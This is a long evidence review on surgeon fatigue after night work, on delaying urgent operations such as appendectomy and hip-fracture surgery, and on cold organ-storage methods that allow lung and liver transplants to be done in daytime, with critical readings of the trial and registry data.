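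Sun's group also looked separately at surgeons who had operated for six to eight hours of the night and can hardly have slept. 2 Minute Medicine's *Operating the day after performing surgery the previous night* reports that their patients' rate of death or major complications was 0.65 percentage points lower, with an interval from 2.27 lower to 0.97 higher. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies against a large effect of losing a night's sleep, though it is still consistent with nearly ten extra deaths or major complications per thousand patients.

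### Surgeons with little time to sleep

Rothschild's group identified the most tired doctors differently, by measuring the time between the end of the overnight procedure and the start of the first procedure the next day, which they called the sleep opportunity. Complications followed 82 of 1,317 procedures (6.2%) when it was six hours or less, and 19 of 559 (3.4%) when it was longer. The odds ratio was 1.72 (1.02 to 2.89). The Rheumatologist, a trade magazine, reported this as a complication rate "170% higher", but an odds ratio of 1.72 means the odds were 72% higher.

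That result is weaker than it appears. The interval only just excludes 1, and part of the gap comes from an unusually low rate among doctors who had more than six hours. Their 3.4% was well below the 4.9% in the comparison group, where nobody had done an overnight procedure, and it is hard to see why working part of the night would make a surgeon safer. Eight more complications among those 559 procedures would have made the two rates about equal. Comparing the 6.2% with the 4.9% instead gives an odds ratio of about 1.3, although this crude calculation ignores the matching.

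The figures also combine surgery with obstetrics. MDedge's *Sleepy Attending Docs = More OR Complications* reports that short sleep was associated with significantly more complications in planned surgery but not in the labour ward. An effect confined to surgery is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance, because each group is smaller than the combined sample.

Chu and colleagues (2011) used a similar threshold in a study of more than 4,000 consecutive heart operations. They found no additional deaths or complications when the surgeon had slept for less than six hours, according to PSNet's *Prospective evaluation of consultant surgeon sleep deprivation and outcomes* (2014). They measured sleep itself, which is closer to what matters than the gap between two procedures. However, six hours is a mild threshold, because it puts a surgeon who slept for five and a half hours in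 the same group as one who did not sleep at all.

### Tired surgeons on simulators

Laboratory tests can detect much smaller changes in performance. Bereuter, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, had 20 surgeons do three keyhole surgery exercises on a practice rig, once when tired and once when rested, in random order. The tired test took place at about 1 to 2 a.m., during a shift that had begun at 10 a.m., when the surgeons had typically been awake for 17 hours. The rested test was in the morning, at least 24 hours after their last night shift, when they had typically been awake for 6 hours.

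Tired surgeons took 192 seconds to move a set of pegs, compared with 142 when rested, and 168 seconds to cut out a circle, compared with 144. They tied a knot about as fast as when rested and made no more errors in any task. In the peg exercise, the nine who described themselves as very tired had a higher peak force than the other eleven (2.7 newtons against 2.2). The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The tired and rested tests also differed in both time of day and time awake, so some of the slowing may come from the body clock and would have faded by the next morning.

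*Sleep Deprivation Adversely Impacts Resident Performance for Simulated Arthroscopy* is closer to the situation of a surgeon who has worked the night before. It tested ten orthopaedic trainees before and after a 24-hour shift in which they slept 3.3 hours on average. Their scores on two simulated exercises in arthroscopy, which is keyhole surgery inside a joint, fell by about 11% and 5%. Practice should have improved their second attempt, so the true effect may be larger, but the sample is tiny.

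Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, reviewed 24 simulator studies and 110 studies of real operations. Tiredness worsened performance in 11 of the simulator studies (46%) and made no difference in 12. Results were worse in 39 of the studies of real operations (35%), better in 9, mixed in 9 and no different in 53. Counting studies this way gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large, precise one. Of the 110 studies of real operations, 86 used the time of the operation as a proxy for tiredness, so they share the mortality studies' problem that patients operated on at night are sicker.

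### Slower surgeons without worse results

A surgeon who performs worse on a simulator after a bad night does not necessarily harm more patients. Reijmerink's group point out that well-practised movements become automatic and hold up under fatigue, so a tired surgeon can still tie a knot. Decisions in unfamiliar situations, however, always need effort and attention. Of the four simulator studies that found a decline in both manual and mental skills, three found a larger decline in mental skills. Surgeons may also try harder with a real patient than with a simulator.

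*Impact of sleep deficiency on surgical performance* (Quan, Landrigan and colleagues, 2023) is the only study to hand that combined observation of real operations with sleep records, and its results suggest a similar split. Observers watched 60 attending surgeons perform 150 operations after a night on call and 210 after a night off, without knowing which were which. The surgeons had slept an average of 5.0 hours before the operations after call and 6.7 hours before the others. The observers rated situational awareness, meaning how well the surgeon kept track of what was going on, as good in 63% of operations after call and 81% of the others. They rated decision-making as good in 82% and 90%, respectively.

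Errors were too rare to support a firm conclusion. They were about three times as frequent after a night on call, but the interval ran from 38% fewer to 16 times as many. The observers could not always see the surgical field, and the physician among them was not a surgeon, so they may have missed subtle mistakes. Harder cases may also have contributed to the lower ratings, since events connected with the difficulty of the procedure were three times as common in the operations after call, and a surgeon may look less in control when the case is harder.

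Quan and colleagues suggest that tired surgeons compensate by slowing down, as surgeons in Dresden did on two of the three exercises. Their data only weakly support this. Operations took longer when surgeons felt less alert, but not when they had slept less, and the link with alertness came mainly from 19 operations on blood vessels. In Sun's much larger study, operations after night work were nearly five minutes shorter.

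Other people in theatre are probably a better safeguard, because an anaesthetist or a nurse has usually slept and may notice what the surgeon has overlooked. According to Health Imaging, Chu's group called heart surgery a "team sport" and thought that colleagues could make up for a tired consultant. A rested team is one advantage of operating in the daytime, and it is lost at 3 a.m. if the whole team has been working since the previous morning.

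Surgeons who have been up all night may also postpone their hardest case or ask a colleague to take it. Nancy Baxter, who worked on the larger Ontario study, told Healthcare Dive that attending physicians have more say than trainees over their schedules and breaks. The studies include only operations that went ahead, so the good results may depend on surgeons being free to cancel.

### Whether fatigue matters

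The averages could hide an effect of fatigue, because records of night work show when a surgeon treated someone, not how long the surgeon slept. Patient Safety Solutions notes that Govindarajan's group relied on billing data to time the night work, though it considers their conclusion likely to be valid. Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who worked on Rothschild's study, objected in The Rheumatologist that a surgeon who began a procedure at 6.30 a.m. after a full night in bed would count as having worked at night. Conversely, a surgeon who spent the night answering telephone calls but treated nobody would count as having had the night off. Both kinds of error make the groups more alike and pull the odds ratio towards 1.

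Averages can also hide a higher risk for a minority of patients. Suppose that one in five surgeons who worked at night got almost no sleep, that bad outcomes among their patients rose by a tenth, and that the other four did as well as usual. The overall rate would rise by only 2%, from 22.4% to about 22.8% in the Ontario data. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.03, at the edge of the reported interval.

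Broad outcomes dilute the effect in much the same way. Many patients return to hospital or develop complications for reasons unrelated to the surgeon's alertness. If lapses in theatre caused a tenth of the bad outcomes in Ontario, and lost sleep made those lapses 20% more common, the overall rate would again rise by only 2%. This would still reassure a patient, whose total risk would hardly change, but it would be less reassuring for someone planning an operation in which a single lapse could be fatal.

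Planned operations also usually make light demands on a surgeon's judgement, because most go as expected. In the few that don't, the surgeon needs the kind of thinking that declines most after sleep loss in simulator tests. A letter to the journal that published the larger Ontario study, *Outcomes of Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), objected that sleep loss impairs strategic planning in a crisis, and that a study restricted to elective operations would not detect this.

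### A daytime operation and a rested operator

Moving an operation to the morning does not guarantee a rested surgeon. If a hospital bans all but the most urgent operations between midnight and 7 a.m., a postponed case may go to a surgeon who has worked on emergencies all night and whose sleep pressure is even higher by morning. To get a rested surgeon, the hospital has to give the case to someone who has slept or delay it until the original surgeon has slept.

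Some hospitals already prohibit surgeons from doing planned operations after a night's work, according to *There's the rub*, while the American College of Surgeons has argued that surgeons should decide for themselves whether to reschedule, ask for help or tell the patient. Surgeons can take into account how the night went, but their judgement may be impaired, and cancelling will disappoint the patient and colleagues.

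The benefit of a ban depends heavily on which estimate is right. If the whole gap in Rothschild's subgroup were due to lost sleep, replacing tired surgeons with rested ones would prevent one complication for about every 35 procedures. Measured against the 4.9% rate in the comparison group, it would prevent one for about every 75. The largest increase in risk compatible with Sun's data implies one for about every 200, and the study's central estimate implies almost no benefit. A ban would affect few operations (2.6% in Sun's hospitals), but postponement is hard on a patient who has fasted, taken time off work and perhaps waited months. Asking a rested colleague to operate avoids most of the delay, although the colleague may not know the patient.

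Surgeons can also be tired after a night off. BreakingNews.ie's *Sleep deprivation of surgeons in Ireland diminishing performance, study says* reports on a study of 20 surgeons at a Dublin hospital, which found that they were short of sleep even before they went on call. In Dresden, half of the surgeons described themselves as moderately sleepy when they were tested in what was supposed to be a rested state. This may be another reason studies find so little difference between surgeons who worked the night before and those who did not.

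## Postponing urgent operations: appendicitis and hip fracture

Postponing a planned operation mostly means a longer wait for the patient. Postponing an urgent one also gives the condition time to get worse, which can outweigh any benefit of a more alert team. Researchers have measured the effect of delay for two common emergencies, appendicitis and hip fracture, by randomly assigning patients to a shorter or a longer wait.

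### How long an inflamed appendix can wait

The main danger of delaying surgery for appendicitis is perforation, in which the appendix bursts and infection spreads into the abdomen. Surgeons traditionally saw perforation as the natural next stage of the disease and operated as fast as they could. But the guideline *Diagnosis and treatment of acute appendicitis* (2020) reports some support for the theory that perforated appendicitis is a separate disease from the milder kind. If so, a few hours' wait would matter much less.

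In *Role of preoperative in-hospital delay on appendiceal perforation while awaiting appendicectomy (PERFECT)*, Jalava, Sallinen and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,822 adults with presumed uncomplicated appendicitis to surgery within 8 hours or within 24 hours, at two hospitals in Finland and one in Norway. They excluded pregnant women and anyone with a fever above 38.5°C, signs of complications on a scan, inflammation throughout the abdomen, or at least 100 mg/L of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

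Surgeons found a perforated appendix in 77 of 907 patients in the 8-hour group (8.5%) and 81 of 896 in the 24-hour group (9.0%). The difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 3.2. Complications within 30 days affected 7% of the 8-hour group and 6% of the 24-hour group, and nobody died.

This non-inferiority trial tested whether the longer wait was acceptably close to the shorter one, not whether it was better. The researchers decided in advance to accept the longer wait if the top of the confidence interval for the increase in perforation stayed below 5 percentage points. It did, but Clay Smith, an editor at JournalFeed, wrote in *The PERFECT RCT* that 5 points seemed high and that even 3.2 would be concerning. An increase of 3.2 points would mean one extra perforation for every 31 patients who waited longer, compared with about one for every 170 on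 the central estimate.

The groups' actual waits also differed by less than the two time limits did. *Appendicitis, "Surgery to see in the morning"* (Mohindra and McLeod, 2023) reports that the median wait was 6 hours in one group and 14 in the other, and that 24% of patients in the 24-hour group had surgery within 8 hours. When the researchers excluded those patients, the perforation rate was 3.1 points higher with the longer wait (−0.2 to 6.4), and the top of that interval is above the 5-point margin. The analysis without them is weaker evidence because hospital staff and circumstances, not chance, determined which of the 24-hour patients had early surgery. The trial is therefore good evidence about an extra wait of about eight hours, roughly one night, but weaker evidence about a full day.

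Observational studies give similar results for the first day. *Meta-analysis of in-hospital delay before surgery as a risk factor for complications* found adjusted odds ratios for complicated appendicitis of 1.07 (0.98 to 1.17) after 7 to 12 hours in hospital and 1.09 (0.95 to 1.24) after 13 to 24 hours. Outcomes look worse after longer delays. In American data cited in the 2020 guideline, 0.1% of patients operated on during their first or second day in hospital died, compared with 0.6% of those operated on during their third. Major complications rose from about 3.5% to 8%. Some of the patients who had surgery on the third day presumably waited because they had other illnesses.

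The time a patient spends ill at home also matters. In *The impact of timing on outcomes in appendicectomy*, the perforation rate was 25.3% among patients who had surgery within 24 hours of their first symptoms, 29.9% after 24 to 48 hours and 40.6% after more than 48 hours. The PERFECT researchers counted from when they assigned patients to a group, so their 24 hours exclude the time patients had already spent in pain.

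The trial also excluded children. *Can Physicians Delay Appendectomy for One Night in Children With Acute Appendicitis?* reports perforation in 16.7% of children who waited 8 to 18 hours and 21.9% of those who had surgery sooner. However, doctors chose who waited and may well have operated on the sickest children first.

### Night and day appendectomies in Finland

In *Nighttime Appendectomy is Safe and has Similar Outcomes as Daytime Appendectomy*, Mönttinen, Kangaspunta and colleagues (2020) studied the risk of operating at night, using the records of 1,198 patients who had an inflamed appendix removed at Tampere University Hospital. Complications followed 4.7% of the 422 operations that began between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and 4.8% of the 776 that began during the rest of the day. After adjustment, the odds ratio for complications at night was 1.02 (0.58 to 1.80).

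The study was not randomised, but the two groups were unusually alike, and about a quarter of the patients in each had complicated appendicitis. The surgeons worked shifts of about 24 hours that began at 7.30 a.m. on weekdays, so one who operated at 2 a.m. had been on duty for more than 18 hours. But they were experienced emergency surgeons who always had a theatre available, and results might be worse at a small hospital with a junior surgeon on duty. The confidence interval also includes an 80% increase in the odds of a complication.

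Patients operated on at night had waited a median of 5 hours for surgery, and those operated on during the day had waited 10. The shorter wait could have hidden some harm from operating at night, but if the PERFECT result is right, waiting five hours longer makes little difference, so the shorter wait couldn't have hidden much.

The two groups nevertheless give opposite advice. Jalava's group suggest that hospitals could use their result to move night operations to the daytime, while Mönttinen's group recommend operating in the next available slot, including at night. Neither the hour of surgery nor a night's wait had a clear effect on patients' health in these studies, so the decision depends on other factors. In Tampere, patients with uncomplicated appendicitis had a median hospital stay of 23 hours after night surgery and 35 hours after day surgery. Despite the longer stay, postponing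 surgery until the daytime lets the night team rest or stay free for a patient who is bleeding.

### Hip fracture

Waiting harms patients with a broken hip more gradually. They lie in bed in pain, often without food and with a urinary catheter, and lying still makes infections and other complications more likely. In *Accelerated surgery versus standard care in hip fracture (HIP ATTACK)*, Borges, Bhandari and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,970 patients aged 45 or over to standard care or to surgery as soon as possible, with a target of 6 hours from diagnosis. The trial took place at 69 hospitals in 17 countries. The median wait was 6 hours in the accelerated group and 24 hours in the standard group.

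Within 90 days, 140 patients in the accelerated group (9%) and 154 in the standard group (10%) had died. The hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.72 to 1.14), so the trial showed no clear effect on deaths but did not rule out a fairly large one. Major complications affected 22% of both groups. Delirium was less common in the accelerated group (9% against 12%), as were urinary tract infections (8% against 10%), and patients went home a day sooner on average. *Accelerated Care of Patients with Hip Fractures* combined this trial with two smaller ones and again found no significant difference in deaths (risk ratio 0.94, 0.78 to 1.14).

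Patients who already have raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, may be less able to wait. Among these patients, 10% died in the accelerated group and 24% in the standard group. Borges and colleagues made this comparison only after the trial, so it needs confirming. If it holds up, hospitals that delay these patients' surgery until morning to make it safer could be increasing their risk.

HIP ATTACK provides little evidence about surgery at 3 a.m., because the researchers enrolled only patients diagnosed during working hours. A patient diagnosed at 11 a.m. would typically have had accelerated surgery at about 5 p.m. Borges and colleagues point out that hospitals have fewer staff after hours, that those staff may be more tired, and that accelerated surgery at those times would need its own trial.

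Many observational studies have linked longer waits with more deaths. Warren, Bretherton and Parker (2024), in *Delay to surgery beyond 12 hours*, followed 10,659 patients at one English hospital. The proportion who died within 30 days rose steadily with the wait, from 4.8% of those who had surgery within 12 hours to 8.6% of those who waited more than 72. The patients who waited longest were also already in worse health. After adjustment, the odds of death were still higher for those who waited more than 12 hours (odds ratio 1.43, 1.06 to 1.99), but the researchers found no significant effect with cutoffs of 24, 48 or 72 hours. It would be odd for harm to appear at 12 hours and fade by 48, so the 12-hour result may be partly due to chance.

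Egger, Mittlmeier and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in their study of 7,184 Swiss patients, *In-hospital outcome after trochanteric femur fractures is related to preoperative delay*. Of those who waited more than 24 hours, 5.4% died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of the others. Once the researchers allowed for age and illness, delay no longer predicted death, though it still predicted complications. Sicker patients often wait because doctors are treating something else first. In *Effects of Capacity-Related Delay to Hip Fracture Surgery on Mortality*, King, Wakefield and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for failing to separate these medical delays from delays caused by a lack of theatre time.

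The trials and the observational studies mostly cover different waits, so they conflict less than they seem to. HIP ATTACK compared waits of 6 and 24 hours, and its researchers warn that the result may not apply where patients wait much longer. *Determinants of mortality after hip fracture surgery in Sweden* describes a regional programme that cut waits to 48 hours or less, after which the adjusted hazard of dying in hospital was about half what it had been (0.51, 0.41 to 0.63). Other parts of care may have improved at the same time, but the drop is large enough that it would be unwise to treat a two-day wait as harmless.

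A rough calculation compares the risk of waiting one night with the risk of operating at night. In HIP ATTACK, an extra 18 hours' wait was associated with about one more death per hundred patients. If harm builds up evenly, a nine-hour overnight wait would cause about five extra deaths per thousand. With a death rate of 10%, the pooled odds ratio of 1.16 for night surgery would mean about 14 extra deaths per thousand, which favours waiting. But the true figure for waiting could be zero or 15, and the estimate for night surgery is based on operations of all kinds, whereas the Norwegian hip fracture register showed no excess deaths after night operations. On this evidence, either waiting until morning or operating at night is defensible.

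### Urgency classes

Hospitals can't do this calculation for every patient, so they sort patients into classes, each with a maximum wait. The British scheme comes from the National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death (NCEPOD), which reviews the quality of hospital care. The four classes are immediate, urgent, expedited and elective. Immediate operations save a life, a limb or an organ and must start within minutes of the decision to operate, interrupting another surgeon's list if necessary. ESAIC's *Definition of the Urgency of Surgery* (2020), which reproduces the scheme, lists a ruptured aortic aneurysm and major injuries to the chest or abdomen among its examples. Staff can schedule elective operations to suit the patient and the hospital.

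The class depends on the patient's condition as well as the operation. NCEPOD classes removal of part of the large bowel as immediate if the patient is bleeding to death, urgent if the bowel has perforated, expedited if a blockage is developing and elective for a cancer that isn't blocking anything. NCEPOD's *Revised Classification of Operation* (2004) recommends that the consultant who will operate assign the class when deciding on surgery. Staff should not relabel an urgent patient as elective just because a place has come up on an elective list, since managers couldn't then see how many urgent operations take place in elective sessions.

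A national audit of emergency laparotomy (major surgery through an opening in the abdomen) divides urgent cases into two groups, each with a time limit in hours. The limits come from the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Traffic lights for emergency theatre escalation*, and the waits come from the College's audit tables.

| Class | Time allowed | Median wait | Reached theatre in time |
|---|---|---|---|
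| Immediate | under 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 71% |
| Urgent (2a) | 2 to 6 hours | 2.8 hours | 83% |
| Urgent (2b) | 6 to 18 hours | 6.2 hours | 76% |
| Expedited | more than 18 hours | 21.4 hours | no target |

These limits largely determine whether a patient has surgery at night. At 11 p.m., a patient who needs an operation within six hours can't wait until morning, but one with an 18-hour limit can. Some schemes have explicit rules for this. Southern Health's *Emergency Surgical Procedures Classification List* (2023), from a Canadian health region, allows surgery at any time of night for patients who need it within six hours, while stable patients with a limit of 24 to 48 hours go into the next open theatre or an unused elective slot.

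Maximum waits also reflect what hospitals can manage. For hip fractures, England pays hospitals a bonus if they operate within 36 hours, and the national guideline calls for surgery on the day of admission or the day after. Warren and colleagues note that the guideline developers had found no point at which shortening the wait further stopped helping, and chose the rule partly for practical reasons. Under the 36-hour limit, a patient admitted at 8 p.m. on Monday has until 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The hospital can avoid operating on Monday night, but a patient who then misses Tuesday's list will probably miss the deadline too.

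### One patient at 11 p.m.

Suppose a scan at 11 p.m. confirms appendicitis in a 35-year-old man. His temperature is 37.6°C, his C-reactive protein is 40 mg/L and the scan shows no perforation, so he could have joined the PERFECT trial. The hospital can operate at 1 a.m. or put him first on the 9 a.m. list, ten hours after the diagnosis.

The trial suggests that waiting will add little risk. If the hospital's surgeons change shifts at 8 a.m., as in Tampere, waiting also replaces a surgeon who has been on duty for more than 17 hours with one who has just arrived. Waiting is reasonable, provided that staff keep examining the patient and operate sooner if he gets worse. The surgeon might also hesitate to wait if the scan shows an appendicolith, a hard lump blocking the appendix. In *Preoperative delay in uncomplicated appendicitis*, Jalava, Sallinen and Mentula (2024) wrote that an appendicolith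 seemed to matter more for perforation than a slightly longer wait, although the trial was not designed to test this.

Now suppose that the same man has a temperature of 39°C and a C-reactive protein of 180 mg/L, and that the scan suggests a perforation. The trial excluded patients like him, so its reassuring result does not apply. *Effect of in-hospital delay on acute appendicitis severity* cites a study by Bolmers and colleagues in which patients with complicated appendicitis had fewer complications and repeat procedures if they had surgery within 8 hours. For him, that means surgery by 7 a.m., or by 5 a.m. if the limit is six hours. In Tampere, complications of surgery for complicated appendicitis were about as common at night (10%) as by day (12%), so waiting seems riskier than operating at night. He should have the operation that night. If the surgeon on duty is exhausted, calling in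 a rested colleague takes much less time than waiting for the morning.

### When the morning list is full

A patient who can safely wait overnight benefits from waiting only if a theatre is free in the morning. Suppose a hospital's emergency theatre has room for six operations between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and five new emergencies arrive during the day. If the hospital has held two patients overnight, it has seven operations to do, and the last runs into the evening. More urgent cases go first, so the patient who could safely wait the night before is the most likely to be delayed again. If he has surgery at 9 p.m., he has waited 22 hours, and his surgeon may have been at work for more than 13.

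None of these researchers counted how often this happens, but it is a realistic risk. In the 24-hour group of the PERFECT trial, a quarter of patients waited 20 hours or more. Someone diagnosed at 11 p.m. who waited that long would have surgery at 7 p.m. the next day or later. A Spanish study of hip fractures, cited in *Pre-Hospital Delays Represent Unnoticed Intervals That Affect Mortality Rates*, found that 27.5% of patients had delays for organisational reasons, such as a lack of operating theatres, and waited 3.9 days on average.

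Giving an emergency patient a planned patient's slot delays the planned patient. The Royal College of Anaesthetists counted 603 emergency procedures on elective lists, 8.0% of the procedures on those lists. In HIP ATTACK, hospitals gave patients assigned to accelerated surgery the next orthopaedic slot, moved the displaced patients down the list and, when necessary, added a slot at the end of the day. The researchers considered this the main drawback of faster surgery, but they followed only the patients with broken hips, so the results don't include any harm to the displaced patients. A hospital that wants to postpone night surgery until the next morning needs to reserve morning operating time for it before filling the elective list.

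## Organ transplants moved from night to day

A donated organ begins to deteriorate as soon as its blood supply stops. Surgeons have traditionally flushed it with a cold solution, packed it in ice and implanted it as fast as they could, so the time of the donation largely determined when the transplant took place. Hoetzenecker, Benazzo and colleagues (2024), in *The Advent of Semi-Elective Lung Transplantation*, put the accepted limit for lungs at 6 to 8 hours. In registry data, survival at 30 days is significantly worse when lungs have gone more than 6 hours without blood flow.

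Donations often happen in the evening or at night, when donor hospitals have an operating theatre free for the teams that each remove a different organ. In the British registry study *Is liver transplantation ‘out-of-hours’ non-inferior to ‘in-hours’ transplantation?*, 71% of organ removals and 69% of the 8,816 liver transplants took place at night. Kidneys keep for longer than livers, and some centres already postpone kidney transplants to the next morning, according to *Is night‐time surgical procedure for renal graft at higher risk than during the day?* (Treacy, Barthe and colleagues, 2021).

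### Results by night and by day

Neither the patient nor the surgeon chooses when an organ becomes available, so comparisons of night and day transplants are less prone to confounding than those of most emergency surgery. The table shows the British liver data alongside three other comparisons. The kidney figures come from a French study, *Impact of Transplantation Timing on Renal Graft Survival Outcomes and Perioperative Complications*. The lung figures come from two papers, *Is Night Surgery a Nightmare for Lung Transplantation?*, from a Paris hospital, and *Outcomes of lung transplantation surgery performed at night*, from Rotterdam (Langmuur, Duijghuisen and colleagues, 2026).

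| Organ and place | Definition of night | Transplants (day / night) | Outcome | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, UK | Start 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 2,715 / 6,101 | Graft failure within a year | 9% | 11% |
| Kidney, France | 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 2,043 / 811 | Severe complication within 30 days | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Lung, Paris | Start 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 168 / 85 | Death within a year | 25% | 21% |
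| Lung, Rotterdam | At least an hour of surgery between 2 and 6 a.m. | 142 / 85 | Death within a year | 22% | 13% |

Only the liver difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared after adjustment for differences in donors and patients. The French kidney result is fairly reassuring, because one would expect the night group to do worse. In that group, 21% of the kidneys came from donors whose hearts had stopped after doctors withdrew treatment, compared with 6% in the day group. Such kidneys go short of oxygen before surgeons remove them.

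The Rotterdam study has the best definition of night, since every night operation overlapped with the circadian low, but it is small. When Langmuur and colleagues redefined night as an incision between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m., the hazard ratio for death was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.16), which does not rule out a modest harm from operating at night. Selection may also have favored the night group, because all six patients with pulmonary hypertension, who are harder to operate on, were in the day group.

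Rotterdam's night teams were also not especially tired. Staff worked shifts of 8 to 24 hours, so a transplant usually began with a fairly fresh team, and anyone who worked at night had no clinical duties the next day. An experienced lung transplant surgeon was nearly always present. The finding is therefore evidence that a hospital can staff nights well enough to match its daytime results, but it is much weaker evidence about surgeons who have already worked since morning.

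Other researchers have found worse results at night. Langmuur and colleagues describe an American study with more major complications and lower five-year survival after lung transplants that began between 6 p.m. and 5 a.m. In another study, primary graft dysfunction, an early injury that stops the lungs from oxygenating blood properly, was more common when blood flow returned to the new lungs between 4 and 8 a.m. But those operations took no longer than others, and the researchers suspected a mismatch between the body clocks of the donor organ and the recipient rather than a tired team.

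The donor's body clock may matter in other organs too. The review *Circadian immune system in solid organ transplantation* lists a study of 31,713 heart transplants in which recipients lived longer if surgeons had clamped the donor's circulation between midnight and noon. In 5,026 kidney transplants, clamping in those hours was associated with fewer kidneys that were slow to start working, while the hour when blood flow returned made no significant difference to survival. If that pattern is real, moving the implantation to the morning would not bring the same benefit, because the benefit depends on when the donor's circulation was clamped.

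### Storing lungs at 10 °C

Surgeons stored donor lungs on ice partly because it was convenient. Researchers reported in 1992 that dog lungs kept better at 10 °C than at 4 °C, but nobody could hold an organ steadily at 10 °C, and surgeons feared what would happen if it grew warmer. They settled on 4 °C as a safety margin, as Hoetzenecker and colleagues recount. In practice, lungs on ice end up nearer 0 °C, according to *Revisiting extended-criteria donors in lung transplantation*, and freezing can injure them.

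Cold slows the chemical reactions that damage tissue deprived of oxygen. Near freezing, it also slows the enzymes that keep cells' salts in balance, so the cells can swell. Researchers in Toronto stored pig lungs for 36 hours, some at 10 °C and others on ice. They found that the lungs kept at 10 °C had less damage to their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and took up oxygen better after implantation.

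The Toronto group and colleagues in Vienna and Madrid then tried the method in patients. Lungs qualified if surgeons had clamped the donor's circulation between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m. A team carried them to the transplant hospital on ice, as usual, then moved them into an incubator set to 10 °C. The transplant could not start before 6 a.m. *Extension of Cold Static Donor Lung Preservation at 10°C* (Ali et al., 2023) reports the results for 70 patients who received these lungs and 140 similar patients whose lungs had stayed on ice.

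The first lung typically spent 12 hours 28 minutes outside the body and the second 14 hours 9 minutes, about twice the usual limit. Three days after surgery, 5.7% of the patients had grade 3 graft dysfunction, compared with 9.3% of the patients whose lungs had stayed on ice. The difference was −3.6 percentage points (−10.5 to 5.3), so the method could be considerably better than ice or somewhat worse. All 70 patients were alive after 30 days, as were 96.4% of the comparison group. *Prolonged lung preservation at ten degrees celsius safe and improves transplantation performance*, in Medical Dialogues, reports one-year survival of 94% and 87% respectively, which the researchers regarded as similar.

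Every transplant in the 10 °C group started at 6 a.m. or later because the protocol required it, so the trial doesn't show what share of a hospital's transplants the method would move. Transplants in Leuven and Prague give a rough idea for a related device, a portable cooler that kept lungs at about 6.5 °C. Provoost, Novysedlak and colleagues (2024) report in *Lung transplantation following controlled hypothermic storage with a portable lung preservation device* that surgeons held the lungs overnight in 26 of 36 transplants, and that policy then changed to daytime surgery. They give the rate of severe graft dysfunction as 2.8%, but a systematic review by Rodrigues, dos Reis and colleagues (2026), *What is the current state of clinical evidence for static lung preservation* devices, lists 33.3% for the same study. The original paper is the more reliable source for this figure, and the review's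 overall conclusion, that the evidence on these devices is of very low quality, doesn't depend on it.

A randomised trial at 15 centres should soon provide better evidence. It is comparing storage of donor lungs for up to 12 hours at 10 °C with conventional storage for up to 6 hours on ice. The main outcome is again grade 3 graft dysfunction after three days, according to UCSF's *10°C vs 4°C Lung Preservation RCT*. The registry copy at PlainTrial lists 317 participants, closed recruitment and an expected completion date of November 2026.

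### Keeping livers on a cold pump

Surgeons in Groningen, Netherlands, preserve donated livers overnight by pumping fluid through them. The liver travels to the hospital on ice. Staff then connect the two vessels that supply it with blood, the portal vein and the hepatic artery, to a machine that circulates oxygen-rich fluid at about 10 °C and low pressure. The cold keeps the liver's energy needs low, and the oxygen lets its cells rebuild their energy supply. The pump runs until surgeons have almost finished removing the recipient's liver.

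Many hospitals already pumped cold fluid through donor livers for an hour or two before transplant, because it reduces the injury that occurs when blood returns to the organ. *Prolonged hypothermic machine perfusion enables daytime liver transplantation* (Brüggenwirth, Lantinga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the pumping could safely continue all night. If the donor team finished removing the liver between 4 p.m. and 4 a.m., the liver stayed on the pump for at least four hours and the transplant began at about 8 a.m. Livers removed at other times were pumped for the usual one to two hours. Assigning livers by finishing time was not true randomisation, but the donor team worked independently of the transplant surgeons and didn't know about the assignment.

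Each group had 12 patients. Livers were typically preserved for a total of 14.5 hours in the overnight group and 7.9 hours in the other group. Three patients in each group had a serious adverse event, every liver worked properly in the early days, and every patient was alive with a working graft after a year. Livers from the overnight group cleared a test dye from the blood at least as fast (24.0% a minute against 19.3%). However, the researchers had excluded the sickest patients and the riskier livers, and zero deaths among 12 people is compatible with a true risk of death as high as about 22%.

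Groningen made the method routine in January 2023. In *Prolonged Dual Hypothermic Oxygenated Machine Perfusion for Daytime Liver Transplant*, Bodewes, Woltjes and colleagues (2026) compared the two years after that change with the two years before it.

| Measure | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 155 | 175 |
| Median preservation time | 9.3 hours | 18.6 hours |
| Blood flow restored between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. | 48% | 85% |
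| Operation finished between 8 a.m. and midnight | 54% | 89% |

The 89% figure is based on a broad definition of daytime. These operations take more than eight hours, so one that counts as daytime can start at 3 p.m. and end just before midnight. The figures also include livers from living donors, whose operations a hospital can schedule anyway, so the shift for livers from deceased donors was probably larger than the table shows.

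Bodewes and colleagues found no significant differences in survival between livers that had spent a long time on the pump and those that had not. Across the three types of liver, 7 of 110 patients (6.4%) died within a year after prolonged pumping, compared with 6 of 121 (5.0%) without it. The adjusted hazard ratio for death was 2.05, but its confidence interval, 0.75 to 5.59, is too wide to show whether prolonged pumping affects the risk. In one subgroup, 5 of 22 patients needed dialysis straight after the operation when the liver had been pumped for a long time, compared with 1 of 34 after a short time. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance and is worth monitoring at other hospitals.

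### Rested teams or better storage

Hospitals that adopt these methods change both how they store organs and when they operate. If their patients do better, the reason might be a rested team, better daytime staffing or an organ in better condition. Neither the 10 °C lung trial nor Groningen's comparison of its results before and after 2023 can separate these explanations.

The small Groningen trial can isolate the effect of storage because surgeons operated on both groups during the day. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that rested surgeons improve results. Results from hearts also suggest that storage alone can help. Vanderbilt Health's *New donor organ storage method helps reduce rates of severe primary graft dysfunction* (2026) reports that hearts kept at 10 °C had lower rates of severe graft dysfunction than hearts kept on ice.

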